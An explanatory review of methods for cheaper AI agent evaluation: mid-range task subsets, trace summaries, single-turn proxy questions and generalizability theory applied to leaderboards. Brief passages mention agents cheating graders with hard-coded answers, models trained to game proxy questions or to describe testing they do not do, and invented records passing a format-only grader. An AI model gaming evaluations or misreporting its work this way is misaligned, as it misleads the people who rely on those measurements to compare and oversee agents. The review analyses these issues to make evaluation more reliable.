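Ndzomga keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of past agents passed, since tasks that split past agents roughly in half should also be informative about new agents. Ndzomga fixed this band in advance, aiming to cut each benchmark by about half. In a later check, widening the band to 10% to 90% raised the rank correlation to about 0.98 but removed only 30% of the tasks. Narrowing it to 45% to 55% removed 90% of the tasks, but the correlations were lower and varied more between benchmarks.

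The data cover eight benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, has results for 101 agents built on 23 scaffolds, with five runs per task. The other seven come from HAL and have much less data, with 13 to 38 agents and two scaffolds per benchmark, and usually one run per task.

Ndzomga compared the rule with five other ways of choosing the same number of tasks. Greedy selection repeatedly adds the task that most improves the prediction of past agents' full-benchmark scores. Stratified selection draws evenly from ten difficulty levels. The other three take random tasks, the easiest tasks or the hardest tasks. Agents can be ranked simply by the share of the selected tasks they pass, but to predict their scores, Ndzomga used ridge regression, which gives each selected task a weight and keeps the weights small to limit overfitting.

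In all five tests, Ndzomga chose the tasks without using any data from the agents whose results were being predicted. The table gives the results for the best selection method on each benchmark, averaged over benchmarks.

| Test | Agents used to choose tasks | Agents predicted | ρ | τ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same scaffold | All others with that scaffold | One at a time | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
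| Leave one agent out | All others | One at a time | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Held-out scaffold | All agents on other scaffolds | All agents on the held-out scaffold | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Over time | All earlier submissions | The next submission | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Random split | 80% | The other 20% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.54 |

Spearman's ρ stayed between 0.90 and 0.96 while R² fell from 0.90 to 0.54. These numbers are somewhat inflated because Ndzomga picked the best method for each benchmark after seeing the results. Averaged over all methods, ρ was 0.85 to 0.91 and R² was 0.46 to 0.74.

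The held-out scaffold test matters most for agents because new scaffolds appear often. Over the six benchmarks where Ndzomga could run this test, the mid-range rule on its own had an average ρ of 0.93, ranging from 0.90 on SWE-bench to 0.98 on Terminal-Bench. On Online Mind2Web, R² was negative even though ρ was above 0.90. Terminal-Bench is the most convincing case because it has 23 scaffolds, while on the HAL benchmarks the test amounts to learning from one scaffold and predicting the other.

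The fall in R² is weaker evidence against predicting scores than it seems. R² was lowest in the random split, where the agents used for selection and the agents predicted come from the same mix of scaffolds, so a change of scaffold can't fully explain the fall. A fifth of the agents on a HAL benchmark is only three to eight agents, and R² can vary a lot in a group that small. Errors in percentage points are easier to interpret. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) measured them on ten agent benchmarks. The average error was 3.7 points with a random fifth of the tasks and 1.8 points with half. That is accurate enough for some purposes, so giving up on scores altogether may be premature.

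### Why the order is easier to preserve

If a subset happens to be easier than the full benchmark, it raises every agent's score, and an error that all agents share doesn't change their order. Ling and colleagues work this out for random subsets. Suppose the evaluator draws k tasks out of N, each agent's results have variance σ² across tasks, and any two agents' results have correlation r. The error in one agent's score then has variance

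c²σ², where c² = (N − k) / (k(N − 1))

From the same assumptions, the error in the difference between two agents has variance

2c²σ²(1 − r)

The error in the difference between two agents' scores shrinks as the agents pass and fail more of the same tasks. With a subset of 50 tasks out of 300 and agents that pass about half of them, σ² is 0.25 and one agent's score has a standard error of 6.5 points. The difference between two agents' scores has a standard error of 9.1 points if their results are uncorrelated, 6.5 if the correlation r is 0.5, and 4.1 if r is 0.8.

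This is a good reason to give every agent the same tasks. If two agents take separate random subsets, their errors are independent and the standard error of the difference goes back up to 9.1 points, however alike the agents are. An adaptive test avoids this problem only if its item response model corrects for difficulty, which depends on the estimated difficulties being accurate.

The formula also shows that a difference is easier to measure than a score only when the correlation is above 0.5. Much of the stability of rankings comes instead from the wide gaps between agents. With r at 0.5, the 50 tasks almost always put two agents in the right order if their full-benchmark scores differ by 20 points, but only 68% of the time if they differ by three.

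The subset ranks agents, each of which is a model with its scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how much the rankings on 22 agent benchmarks reflect lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and scaffold, but 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models. These rankings are therefore much less useful to someone who wants to know which model is better regardless of scaffold, and running all the tasks wouldn't fix that.

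### Dropping the hardest tasks

Averaged over all benchmarks and tests, ρ was 0.91 for the mid-range rule, 0.89 for the easiest tasks, 0.88 for stratified selection, 0.84 for greedy selection, 0.82 for random tasks and 0.64 for the hardest tasks. Ndzomga concludes that the choice of which tasks to leave out matters most.

A task that nearly every agent fails provides little information about which agent is better. If a strong agent passes 5% of very hard tasks and a weak one passes 1%, the strong agent scores higher on 20 such tasks only 57% of the time, and most of the remaining cases are ties. If two agents pass 60% and 40% of mid-range tasks, the better one scores higher on 20 of those tasks 87% of the time, even though the gap in ability is only half as large under the one-parameter model. The few passes on very hard tasks may also come from lucky guesses or grading flaws.

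The easiest tasks do well because they are often the same as the mid-range ones. Most CORE-Bench tasks are hard for most agents, so the easiest third have pass rates in the middle band, and the two methods choose identical subsets. The overlap is 95% on SWE-bench and 93% on TAU-bench. USACO has many tasks that nearly every agent passes, so the overlap is only 14%, and the easiest tasks give a lower ρ than the mid-range ones (0.86 against 0.94).

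The rule works poorly when few tasks fall in the middle of the range. Only four of SciCode's 65 tasks fall in the band. With one run per task, four tasks allow only five possible scores, so many of the 24 agents must tie, and ρ drops to 0.74. When the band holds fewer than 10% of the tasks, Ndzomga recommends widening it, first to 25–75% and then to 15–85%. SciCode also accounts for about half of the rule's average advantage over random selection. Random sets of four SciCode tasks had an average ρ of only 0.36. Without SciCode, the averages are 0.94 for the mid-range rule and 0.88 for random selection.

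The band also reveals little about the ability of an exceptionally strong new agent, which will pass most of its tasks because they were of middling difficulty for past agents. The tasks that would best separate two such agents are among the hard ones that the rule drops. Ndzomga accepts that a large jump in ability can make the subset out of date, and recommends a full run when that happens.

### What the subset saves

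The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on the seven benchmarks other than SciCode. Ndzomga estimates that this would save $447 for one typical agent on the six HAL benchmarks among those seven, where full runs would cost about $723.

Ndzomga's estimate assumes that cost falls in proportion to the number of tasks, so the real saving could be higher or lower. If an evaluator keeps 40 tasks out of 100 and they cost twice as much on average as the 60 it drops, the saving is 43%, not 60%. If they cost half as much, it is 75%. Failed runs tend to cost more than successful ones, so dropping the hardest tasks may save more than their number suggests, while dropping the easiest may save less. An evaluator with cost records could check this, and could also leave out the most expensive tasks in the band.

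### Does it matter which tasks the subset contains?

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fixed subset of a benchmark that tests whether an AI agent is a good teammate. In each task, the agent works in a small team where one member causes a problem, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut. The full benchmark has 240 tasks in eight categories, and each task takes five runs. The leaderboard has 24 entries, one for each of 18 models and a second for six of them at high reasoning effort.

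Wu and colleagues chose the subset's 40 tasks, five from each category, by greedy search. The subset takes 17% of the full benchmark's runs and ranks the 24 entries in nearly the same order (τ = 0.95), but its scores differ from the full benchmark's by 2.3 points on average and by up to 9.8.

Those figures come from the same entries that the search used. Wu and colleagues also chose the subset using half of the entries and tested it on the other half. Over 40 repetitions, τ was 0.90 and the average error was 3.4 points. Random subsets with five tasks per category had a τ of 0.88 and an error of 3.7 points. The search therefore added little, and Wu and colleagues remark that any balanced subset of this size keeps most of the order.

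This supports the idea of a fixed subset but weakens the case for any particular rule for choosing it. Ndzomga objects to random selection because an evaluator makes only one draw, which may be a bad one. On Online Mind2Web, ρ ranged from 0.54 to 0.96 depending on the draw. Ling and colleagues also find that most random subsets are good and a few are very bad. Their remedy, BestRand, runs five existing models on a random pool of tasks four times the size of the planned subset. It then draws 128 random subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores come closest to their scores on the whole pool. When the subset was a fifth of the tasks, BestRand reduced the average error on agent benchmarks from 3.7 to 3.1 points.

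Ling and colleagues also tested the methods on new models that differ from the old ones in score range, family or release date. All the methods that learn from past results did worse than random sampling. For example, *tinyBenchmarks* had an average error of 2.4 points, compared with 2.0 for random sampling. These errors aren't specific to agents, but they are consistent with Ndzomga's finding that greedy selection overfits.

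### Close rivals and safety thresholds

A high rank correlation is easy to get when the agents' scores are far apart. Scores on the teammate benchmark range from 19 to 82, so most pairs are easy to order correctly. Near the top, however, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort scores 76.8, Gemini 4 Argon 76.6 and GPT-6 Astra 76.5, and a subset with an average error of 2.3 points can't reliably rank those three. The correlations in these studies are also slightly inflated because the runs in the subset count towards the full-benchmark score. On SWE-bench, 21 of the 50 tasks count towards both scores, so a lucky pass on one of them raises both.

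*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposes a more useful measure: the smallest gap in full-benchmark scores at which a subset orders at least 80% of pairs correctly. Its results come from single-turn questions, not agent tasks. With ten questions, one selection method had a rank correlation of 0.73 on one benchmark and 0.43 on another, yet the smallest gap it could detect was six points on both. In a group of 32 models of similar size, 51% of the pairs differed by at most five points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and subsets of 25 questions couldn't reliably order those pairs. By the same 80% standard, the 50 tasks out of 300 in the earlier example can reliably order two agents only if their full-benchmark scores differ by at least about five and a half points.

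Defenders of rankings can reply that such small gaps rarely matter. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts models' scores on benchmarks they haven't taken, considers only pairs of models whose true scores differ by more than a set margin, and finds that prediction errors rarely reverse their order. The full benchmark isn't much help in ranking close rivals either. With one run on each of 50 tasks, chance can easily reverse the order of two agents that are three points apart. A leaderboard should report such agents as tied, whether it uses the subset or the full benchmark.

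Safety thresholds are a more serious problem. A developer might promise stricter safeguards once an agent can pass half of a set of hacking tasks, but couldn't tell from a first-place ranking whether a new agent had crossed that line. The mid-range rule may also drop the hard tasks that would be the clearest sign of danger if an agent passed them. Ndzomga agrees that the rule is inappropriate for claims about absolute capability, and recommends that anyone who must report a score from the subset give the predicted full-benchmark score with a confidence interval.

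Ndzomga's more fundamental reply is that absolute scores are misleading even when the evaluator runs every task. Benchmark tasks aren't a representative sample of real work, many graders accept wrong results, and the score depends on the scaffold as well as the model. The ranking is still right if these faults stretch or shift all scores alike, but they don't always do so. For example, a grader that accepts hard-coded answers inflates the scores of the agents that cheat most, which changes the ranking.

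A developer could replace some threshold checks with comparisons by running an older agent, already judged safe, on the same subset. The ranking offers some reassurance if the new agent clearly does no better, but if it does better, the developer still needs to know by how much.

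## The case for learning more from each run, or replacing runs with cheaper questions

Cost weighting and the mid-range rule are both ways to choose which tasks to run, and both use only whether the agent passed or failed each one. An average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84, and a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information (0.6 bits if the agent had an 85% chance of passing). Each run also produces a trace, a log of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs that can be 100,000 characters long. Some researchers think evaluators waste most of what they pay for by ignoring the trace, and that using each run better could save more than choosing tasks better. Others would skip the runs and predict an agent's score from single-turn questions that cost about a cent each.

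### From traces to a map of agents

Johnson and Helm, in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, predict a new agent's score by finding past agents that worked in a similar way. First, a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads each task and writes a rubric for it. The rubric's six fields cover how the agent understood the problem, found the relevant code, reproduced the bug, edited the code, checked the fix and finished. For example, in a SWE-bench task where the web framework Django wrongly accepts usernames ending in a line break, the rubric lists the two pieces of code that need the same small change.

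The language model then reads the trace of each run and fills in every field in 30 to 60 words. On the Django task, two agents made the same correct edit. One wrote test scripts that crashed, checked the fix with a small script of its own and never ran Django's tests. The other confirmed the bug first and ran all 494 tests in the relevant suite afterwards. Both would probably get the same grade, but the second agent's habits might help it more on harder tasks.

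Next, a text encoder turns each summary into a list of numbers, called a vector. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Johnson and Helm join the six vectors for a run and subtract the average over all agents on that task, which leaves only what was unusual about this agent's run.

To compare agents A and B, they average the similarity of their runs over all pairs of tasks:

s(A, B) = Σ k(t, t′) · ⟨v(A, t), v(B, t′)⟩ / Σ k(t, t′)

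Here v(A, t) is the vector for agent A's run on task t, and the angle brackets denote the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The weight k is 1 when the two task descriptions are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they become less alike. The squared distance between the agents is s(A, A) + s(B, B) − 2s(A, B). Multidimensional scaling, a standard technique, uses these distances to place each agent on a map with 8 or 16 dimensions, much as you could draw a map of cities from a table of the distances between them.

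*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) develops this kind of map for language models. The map can include models that never answered the same questions, because it is built by comparing responses to similar questions as well as identical ones. An evaluator can therefore place a new agent on the map after a single run.

Johnson and Helm then fit a ridge regression that predicts the reference agents' full-benchmark scores from their positions, and apply it to the new agent's position. This prediction doesn't use the new agent's grades, so it could help where grading is expensive or needs an expert. Finally, they take a weighted average of this prediction and one from the two-parameter item response model, using the weight that works best on the reference agents.

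### How many runs a trace is worth

Johnson and Helm tested the method on 107 agents from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and 65 from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The table gives the mean absolute error when the new agent runs 1, 5 or 20 random tasks.

| Prediction from | SWE-bench: 1 | 5 | 20 | Terminal-Bench: 1 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of reference agents | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.139 | 0.155 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
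| Share of tasks passed | 0.442 | 0.175 | 0.082 | 0.396 | 0.164 | 0.073 |
| Item response theory | 0.127 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.137 | 0.097 | 0.052 |
| Map of traces | 0.081 | 0.069 | 0.060 | 0.127 | 0.107 | 0.093 |
| Blend of the last two | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.043 | 0.122 | 0.090 | 0.050 |

With one SWE-bench task, item response theory barely improves on guessing that the new agent is average. Using the trace from the same run lowers the error from 0.13 to 0.08. With 20 tasks, the passes and failures provide most of the information the evaluator needs, and adding the traces only lowers the error from 0.048 to 0.043. Choosing the tasks adaptively lowers most of these errors further.

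The gain on SWE-bench is worth about five extra runs at every budget. Item response theory would need about 6 tasks to match the blend's error with 1, 10 to match it with 5, and 25 to match it with 20, if its error falls as one over the square root of the number of tasks, as it roughly does between 5 and 20. At the $2 a run that Johnson and Helm assume, this saves $10 per agent. On Terminal-Bench, the traces are worth only one or two extra runs. Reading the traces is worthwhile for someone who can afford just a few runs, but someone who plans to run 50 tasks gains little.

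The results for comparing two agents are similar. Among pairs of SWE-bench agents whose scores differ by at least five points, one run per agent identifies the better agent 88% of the time with the blend and 79% of the time with item response theory. With five runs per agent, all the methods are right more than 90% of the time and the traces no longer help. On Terminal-Bench, item response theory alone is the most accurate at every budget tested.

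Johnson and Helm treat the cost of the summaries as negligible, but whether it is depends on the model that writes them. The Django trace has about 99,000 characters, or roughly 25,000 tokens. Reading it in full would cost a quarter of a cent at $0.10 per million input tokens, or 38 cents at the $15 charged for Claude Opus 4.1. If every trace were this long, reading the traces of 107 reference agents on 100 tasks each would cost about $27 at the lower price and $4,000 at the higher one. Johnson and Helm shortened the traces and used a cheap model, so their bill was probably small. They had planned to try other models too, but a provider banned their account because it interpreted the large number of summaries as an attempt to distil its model, which means training another model on its output.

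### Style as a stand-in for ability

A trace can also be used to identify the agent or model that produced it. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) reports that coding agents can be identified from traces alone nearly 90% of the time, against 11% by chance. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) identifies models by the order of their actions, the commands they use and how they recover from errors, after removing the names of the model and its provider.

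If the map groups agents by writing style, it could mislead the regression. Suppose most reference agents built on Claude models score well. The map would place a weak new Claude agent among them, and the regression would predict too high a score. The problem would go unnoticed until a new agent scored differently from others built on the same model family.

Johnson and Helm designed the summaries partly to remove such signals. They tested this by training simple classifiers to predict the source of a run from its vector. With one of the seven text encoders they tried, the classifier identified the right model family 97% of the time from raw traces and 36% of the time from the summaries, where chance is 12%. For the individual agent, accuracy fell from 89% to 20%, where chance is 1%. The summaries therefore remove much, but not all, of the information that identifies an agent.

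Their stronger reply is that they computed the errors in the table after removing, for each new agent, every reference agent tagged with the same model family. The regression therefore couldn't simply reuse the scores of related agents, yet the map still beat item response theory with one task on both benchmarks.

However, this check leaves some related agents on the map. More than 40 of the 107 SWE-bench agents have no family tag, because Johnson and Helm couldn't derive one from the submission data. One of these, a version of Refact Agent, has "claude-4-sonnet" in its name, and would apparently stay among the reference agents when another Claude agent is tested. OpenAI's GPT and o-series models also have separate tags. The errors could therefore be higher for a family with no relatives on the map.

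Hiding identity may not be what makes the summaries useful, either. Johnson and Helm also tried a generic rubric with the same six fields but no task details. Its summaries revealed the model family 64% of the time. With one SWE-bench task, they still predicted scores slightly better than the task-specific summaries did (an error of 0.079 against 0.081). The task-specific rubric had a clearer advantage on Terminal-Bench and with more tasks.

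### Using traces only in training

In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation*, Duan and colleagues use past agents' traces to train a better item response model. Their method, PTA-IRT, then needs only a new agent's passes and failures, so nobody has to summarize its runs.

The method uses the four-parameter model. A language model summarizes each past run under four headings: the goal, the context the agent explored, its edits and its overall path. During training, a neural network uses the summary of agent i's run on task j to shift the task's discrimination and difficulty:

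aᵢⱼ = aⱼ + Δaᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ = bⱼ + Δbᵢⱼ

Suppose two agents fail a task, but one never finds the right file while the other fixes the right function and misses one case. Both runs get the same pass/fail score, but the shifts let the model represent the task as harder for the first agent than for the second. The floor and ceiling stay fixed because Duan and colleagues regard them as properties of the task and its grading.

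The new agent has no summaries for tasks it hasn't run, so the shifted parameters can't be used to predict its score. Duan and colleagues therefore train two predictors together, a "teacher" that uses the shifted parameters and a "student" that uses only the shared ones, aⱼ and bⱼ. The student learns to match both the real results and the teacher's probabilities, so the shared parameters absorb some of the information in the summaries. To score a new agent, the evaluator fits its ability θ to the results on the selected tasks and uses the student to predict the rest.

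Duan and colleagues choose a fixed subset of tasks. They sort the benchmark's tasks into difficulty levels by past pass rates and divide the budget among the levels in proportion to their size. Within each level, they pick the tasks with the most Fisher information, averaged over past agents, and give lower priority to tasks with few usable summaries.

They tested the method on four versions of SWE-bench, using a tenth of the tasks. The last column below applies the previous section's formula for random subsets to an agent that passes half of the tasks, which is the case with the largest error. That column isn't from their paper.

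| Benchmark | Agents | Tasks run | Error of PTA-IRT | τ | Error of a random subset, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 35 | 30 of 300 | 0.045 | 0.836 | 0.069 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 70 | 50 of 500 | 0.043 | 0.872 | 0.054 |
| SWE-bench (full) | 14 | 229 of 2,294 | 0.048 | 0.956 | 0.025 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 14 | 73 of 730 | 0.029 | 0.890 | 0.044 |
| Average | | | 0.041 | 0.888 | 0.048 |

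PTA-IRT did better than all seven earlier methods that Duan and colleagues tried, whose average errors ranged from 0.126 to 0.287. But those methods are weak baselines, since counting passes on random tasks would give an average error of at most about 0.048, and Duan and colleagues didn't include that comparison. By this estimate, PTA-IRT is more accurate than random sampling on three of the benchmarks but has about twice the error on the full SWE-bench, where 229 random tasks are already a good sample.

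Duan and colleagues ran ablations, removing one part of the method at a time, which show how much the traces contribute. Without the summaries in the model that selects tasks, the average error rose from 0.041 to 0.054. Without the teacher it rose to 0.068, though almost all of that increase came from Lite and Pro, and the error on Verified hardly changed. The error rose most, to 0.176, when they dropped the difficulty levels, which are unrelated to the traces, and took the most informative tasks overall.

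They also erased some of the summaries before training. Erasing all of them lowered τ on Lite to about 0.78, the same as when the selection model used no summaries. Erasing half without correcting for the gaps lowered it further, to 0.735, so an incomplete set of summaries can be worse than none. Giving less weight to the damaged records prevented much of the loss.

The test used a random quarter of the agents each time and didn't hold out model families, so a new agent's relatives were usually in the training data. These results therefore provide less evidence about unfamiliar models than Johnson and Helm's do.

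### Predicting agent scores from single-turn questions

One way to reduce the cost of agent runs is to replace them with cheaper tests. *APTBench* (2025) turns agent tasks and successful traces into multiple-choice and text-completion questions for models still in pre-training, which can't yet follow instructions well enough to act as agents. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* replaces long runs with short ones. In its preliminary results, a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench scores, but the predictions for individual agents had large error bars.

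*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) uses 14 models' results on 19 existing single-turn benchmarks to predict the models' scores on four agent benchmarks, all run with the OpenHands scaffold. The single-turn questions cover subjects such as reasoning, planning, coding and reading web pages. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, most of them cost about a cent each, while a SWE-bench Verified task costs $1.19. Asking 100 questions therefore costs a dollar or two, compared with $595 for all of SWE-bench Verified.

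PACE scores each question on relevance and leverage. Relevance is the absolute value of the rank correlation between the models' results on the question and their scores on the agent benchmark. Leverage measures how much the question contributes to the main patterns of difference between models across all the questions. Song and colleagues choose some questions by relevance alone and others by relevance multiplied by leverage, fit a regression to each group, and blend the two predictions.

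The agent scores are noisy because each benchmark has only 102 to 500 tasks. To account for this noise, Song and colleagues resample the tasks 300 times and fit the regression to all the resulting scores. This reduced the average error from 4.6 to 3.8 points.

They left out one model at a time, chose 100 questions using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score:

| Agent benchmark | What the agent does | Mean absolute error | ρ | Pairs in the right order |
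|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search | 5.8 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixes reported bugs | 2.1 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixes bugs reported with images | 2.2 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Writes tests that expose bugs | 5.1 points | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 points | 0.81 | 84% |

Random samples of agent tasks cost about 100 times as much as PACE for the same accuracy. This makes PACE attractive for checking a model repeatedly during training, or for choosing which models to evaluate fully. It can't replace the full evaluation, because adding questions reduces its average error only slightly, from 4.0 points with 25 questions to 3.4 with 500.

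PACE's small error on SWE-bench Verified doesn't show that it ranks models well. Lasso, a standard regression method that Song and colleagues tested for comparison, had an error of only 2.8 points there, even though its ranking was almost unrelated to the true one (ρ = 0.15). The models' scores are evidently so close together that a method can predict them well without ranking the models correctly. PACE ranked them much better than Lasso did, but still put about one pair in five in the wrong order.

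With so many questions and so few models, a question can also look predictive by chance. If six of the 13 models pass a question, and passing it is unrelated to being a good agent, the chance that those six are exactly the six best or the six worst agents is 1 in 858. In a pool of 44,238 such questions, about 50 would look like perfect predictors. The results for left-out models show that PACE finds more than coincidences, but they don't show that any particular question belongs in the test.

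Of the 100 questions chosen to predict SWE-bench Verified scores, 34 are about web pages and 29 are visual puzzles, although the agent's task involves only text. Song and colleagues explain that nearly all the models can answer the coding questions, so harder visual ones distinguish better between them. Another possibility is that the visual questions separate commercial models trained on many images from open-weight models that specialize in code. If so, the prediction would be too low for a new model that is excellent at code but poor at images.

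### Unfamiliar models and gamed tests

Song and colleagues say their main limitation is that the models used to fit the regression have to resemble the ones it will be used on. Leaving out one model at a time hardly tests this. Eleven of the 14 models have a close relative in the set, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 or Kimi K2 and K2.5, so the regression had usually been fitted on a similar model.

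Evidence from a larger group of models suggests that differences between developers matter. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares 34 models on SWE-bench Verified and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, using mostly self-reported scores from developers, and finds a correlation of 0.72. Predicting a model's GPQA score from its SWE-bench score leaves a 95% range of 16 points either way, and the same figures imply about 23 points either way when predicting SWE-bench from GPQA. Google's models tended to do better on the science questions than their coding scores suggested, and Anthropic's tended to do worse. PACE combines questions from many benchmarks and should predict better than GPQA alone, but a regression fitted to one developer's models could still be wrong about another's.

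Single-turn questions also provide no information about the scaffold. In the Terminal-Bench results that Johnson and Helm list, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 63% with the Terminus 2 scaffold and 82% with Forge. The model would give the same answers to PACE's questions in both cases, so PACE would predict the same score for two agents that are 19 points apart. Methods that use traces or results from real runs can detect such a difference.

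Proxies are also easier to game. A developer who knows the 100 questions could train a model on them and raise its predicted score without making it a better agent. Traces can be gamed too, because a model could learn to describe careful testing that does little to improve its work. Duan and colleagues' method is less vulnerable to this because it can score a new agent from its passes and failures alone. Song and colleagues suggest replacing the questions regularly, keeping them private, or drawing a new set for each evaluation. But each new set has to predict agent scores as well as the old one did, which is hard to establish with only 14 models.

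## The case that task choice is not the main source of error

All the proposals so far judge a cheap evaluation by how closely it reproduces the results of the full benchmark. If those results are unreliable, even a subset that reproduces them perfectly will contain the same errors.

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found an extreme case in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. In its tasks, an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable server and submit a clean set. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scaffold retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the results by itself, so it hardly mattered which model it called. The grader checked the format of the submission but not the data, so it gave invented records the same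 mark as correct ones. No choice of tasks would have shown which model was better, though almost any subset would have reproduced those scores.

Zhang and colleagues then left these steps to the model and graded the records against the true ones. Eight models that had been indistinguishable now scored from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 7B. Either change alone wasn't enough to separate them.

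Few benchmarks are likely to be this flawed. For ordinary ones, sceptics need to measure how much of a leaderboard's order comes from the models and how much from the testing method.

### Splitting a result into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for human tests, separates the sources of error in a test score. Suppose three examiners mark every student's essays. An examiner who is strict with everyone lowers all the marks but doesn't change the students' order. An examiner who likes one student's style moves that student up the order, and this can be corrected only by adding examiners, not by setting more essays for the same ones.

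Scaffolds affect language models in a similar way. For a pass-or-fail task, the theory splits the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), into

average + model + scaffold + task + (model × scaffold) + (model × task) + (scaffold × task)

The terms in brackets are interactions. The model × scaffold term is positive when a model does better with a scaffold than their separate averages predict. Without the scaffold and interaction terms, this is the Rasch model, with the model's term as ability and the task's term as difficulty with the sign reversed.

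Each term has a variance, which the evaluator estimates from past results. A "decision study" then uses these variances to predict how reliable a new design would be. For ranking models with n_T tasks and n_S scaffolds, the formula is

reliability = σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MT/n_T + σ²_MS/n_S + σ²_e/(n_T·n_S))

Here σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MT and σ²_MS are the variances of the model-by-task and model-by-scaffold interactions, and σ²_e is leftover noise. The terms for tasks and scaffolds on their own drop out because they raise or lower all models' scores equally. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and equals the squared correlation between the measured results and those the evaluator would get by averaging over all similar tasks and scaffolds.

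In this invented example, σ²_M and σ²_MT are 1, σ²_MS is 0.8 and σ²_e is 3.3, the value that the logistic curve implies:

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 2 | 50 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.75 |

Going from 50 tasks to 500 multiplies the cost by ten and raises reliability by 0.02. With one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 1/1.8, or 0.56, because adding tasks does not reduce the model × scaffold variance. Spreading the same 50 runs over five scaffolds raises reliability to 0.75.

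Someone choosing a complete agent also wants the test to detect scaffold differences, so σ²_MS and the scaffold's own variance count as signal. If the scaffold variance is 0.5 and the scaffold × task variance is 1, a 50-task test ranks agents with a reliability of 0.96.

### Reliability on public leaderboards

Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 29,923 runs from HAL, covering nine benchmarks, 54 models (a model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two) and 13 scaffolds. The data are patchy, with two or three scaffolds per benchmark and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appearing on only one benchmark. They therefore used a Bayesian version of the model, which limits estimates based on little data to plausible values and carries their uncertainty through to the results.

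The first four numeric columns of the table give shares of the total variance, and the rest is in the task interactions and leftover noise. Inter-scaffold reliability measures how well two scaffolds agree on the order of the models when both run the same tasks.

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Model × scaffold | Task | Reliability of model ranking | With unlimited tasks | Inter-scaffold reliability |
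|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 11.3% | 18.0% | 1.6% | 36.2% | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| SciCode | 5.7% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 2.0% | 25.8% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| TAU-bench Airline | 3.5% | 18.0% | 2.0% | 24.4% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| SWE-bench Verified (50 tasks) | 14.2% | 26.0% | 13.0% | 27.7% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
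| USACO | 4.9% | 9.0% | 6.6% | 45.0% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| GAIA | 4.2% | 19.4% | 7.9% | 28.0% | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 2.4% | 18.1% | 5.8% | 33.1% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Online Mind2Web | 0.9% | 8.5% | 2.9% | 37.2% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The shares and the last column are posterior means, and the other two columns are posterior medians, so small differences between columns mean little.

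Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by 0.10 on TAU-bench, the largest gain on any of the benchmarks, and by only 0.005 on Online Mind2Web, which already has 300 tasks. The highest reliability that adding tasks can achieve depends on the ratio of model variance to model × scaffold variance, which is seven on CORE-Bench Hard and one third on Online Mind2Web. Doubts about the model ranking matter much less to someone buying a complete agent, since the agent rankings were reliable on every benchmark.

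The published ceilings match those calculated from the variance shares only when n_S is 1, so they apparently describe rankings made with a single scaffold. Adding a second scaffold would raise the ceiling a lot. On SWE-bench, the shares give a ceiling of 0.52 with one scaffold and 0.69 with two.

These estimates are less certain than they appear in the table. On the SWE-bench subset, only two of the 24 models ran with both scaffolds, and on USACO only one of 13 did, so the data provide little evidence about the interaction there. Even on Online Mind2Web, where most models ran with both, the 95% interval for inter-scaffold reliability is 0.004 to 0.58. HAL also usually pairs a general-purpose scaffold with one made for the benchmark, and results from two general-purpose scaffolds might agree better.

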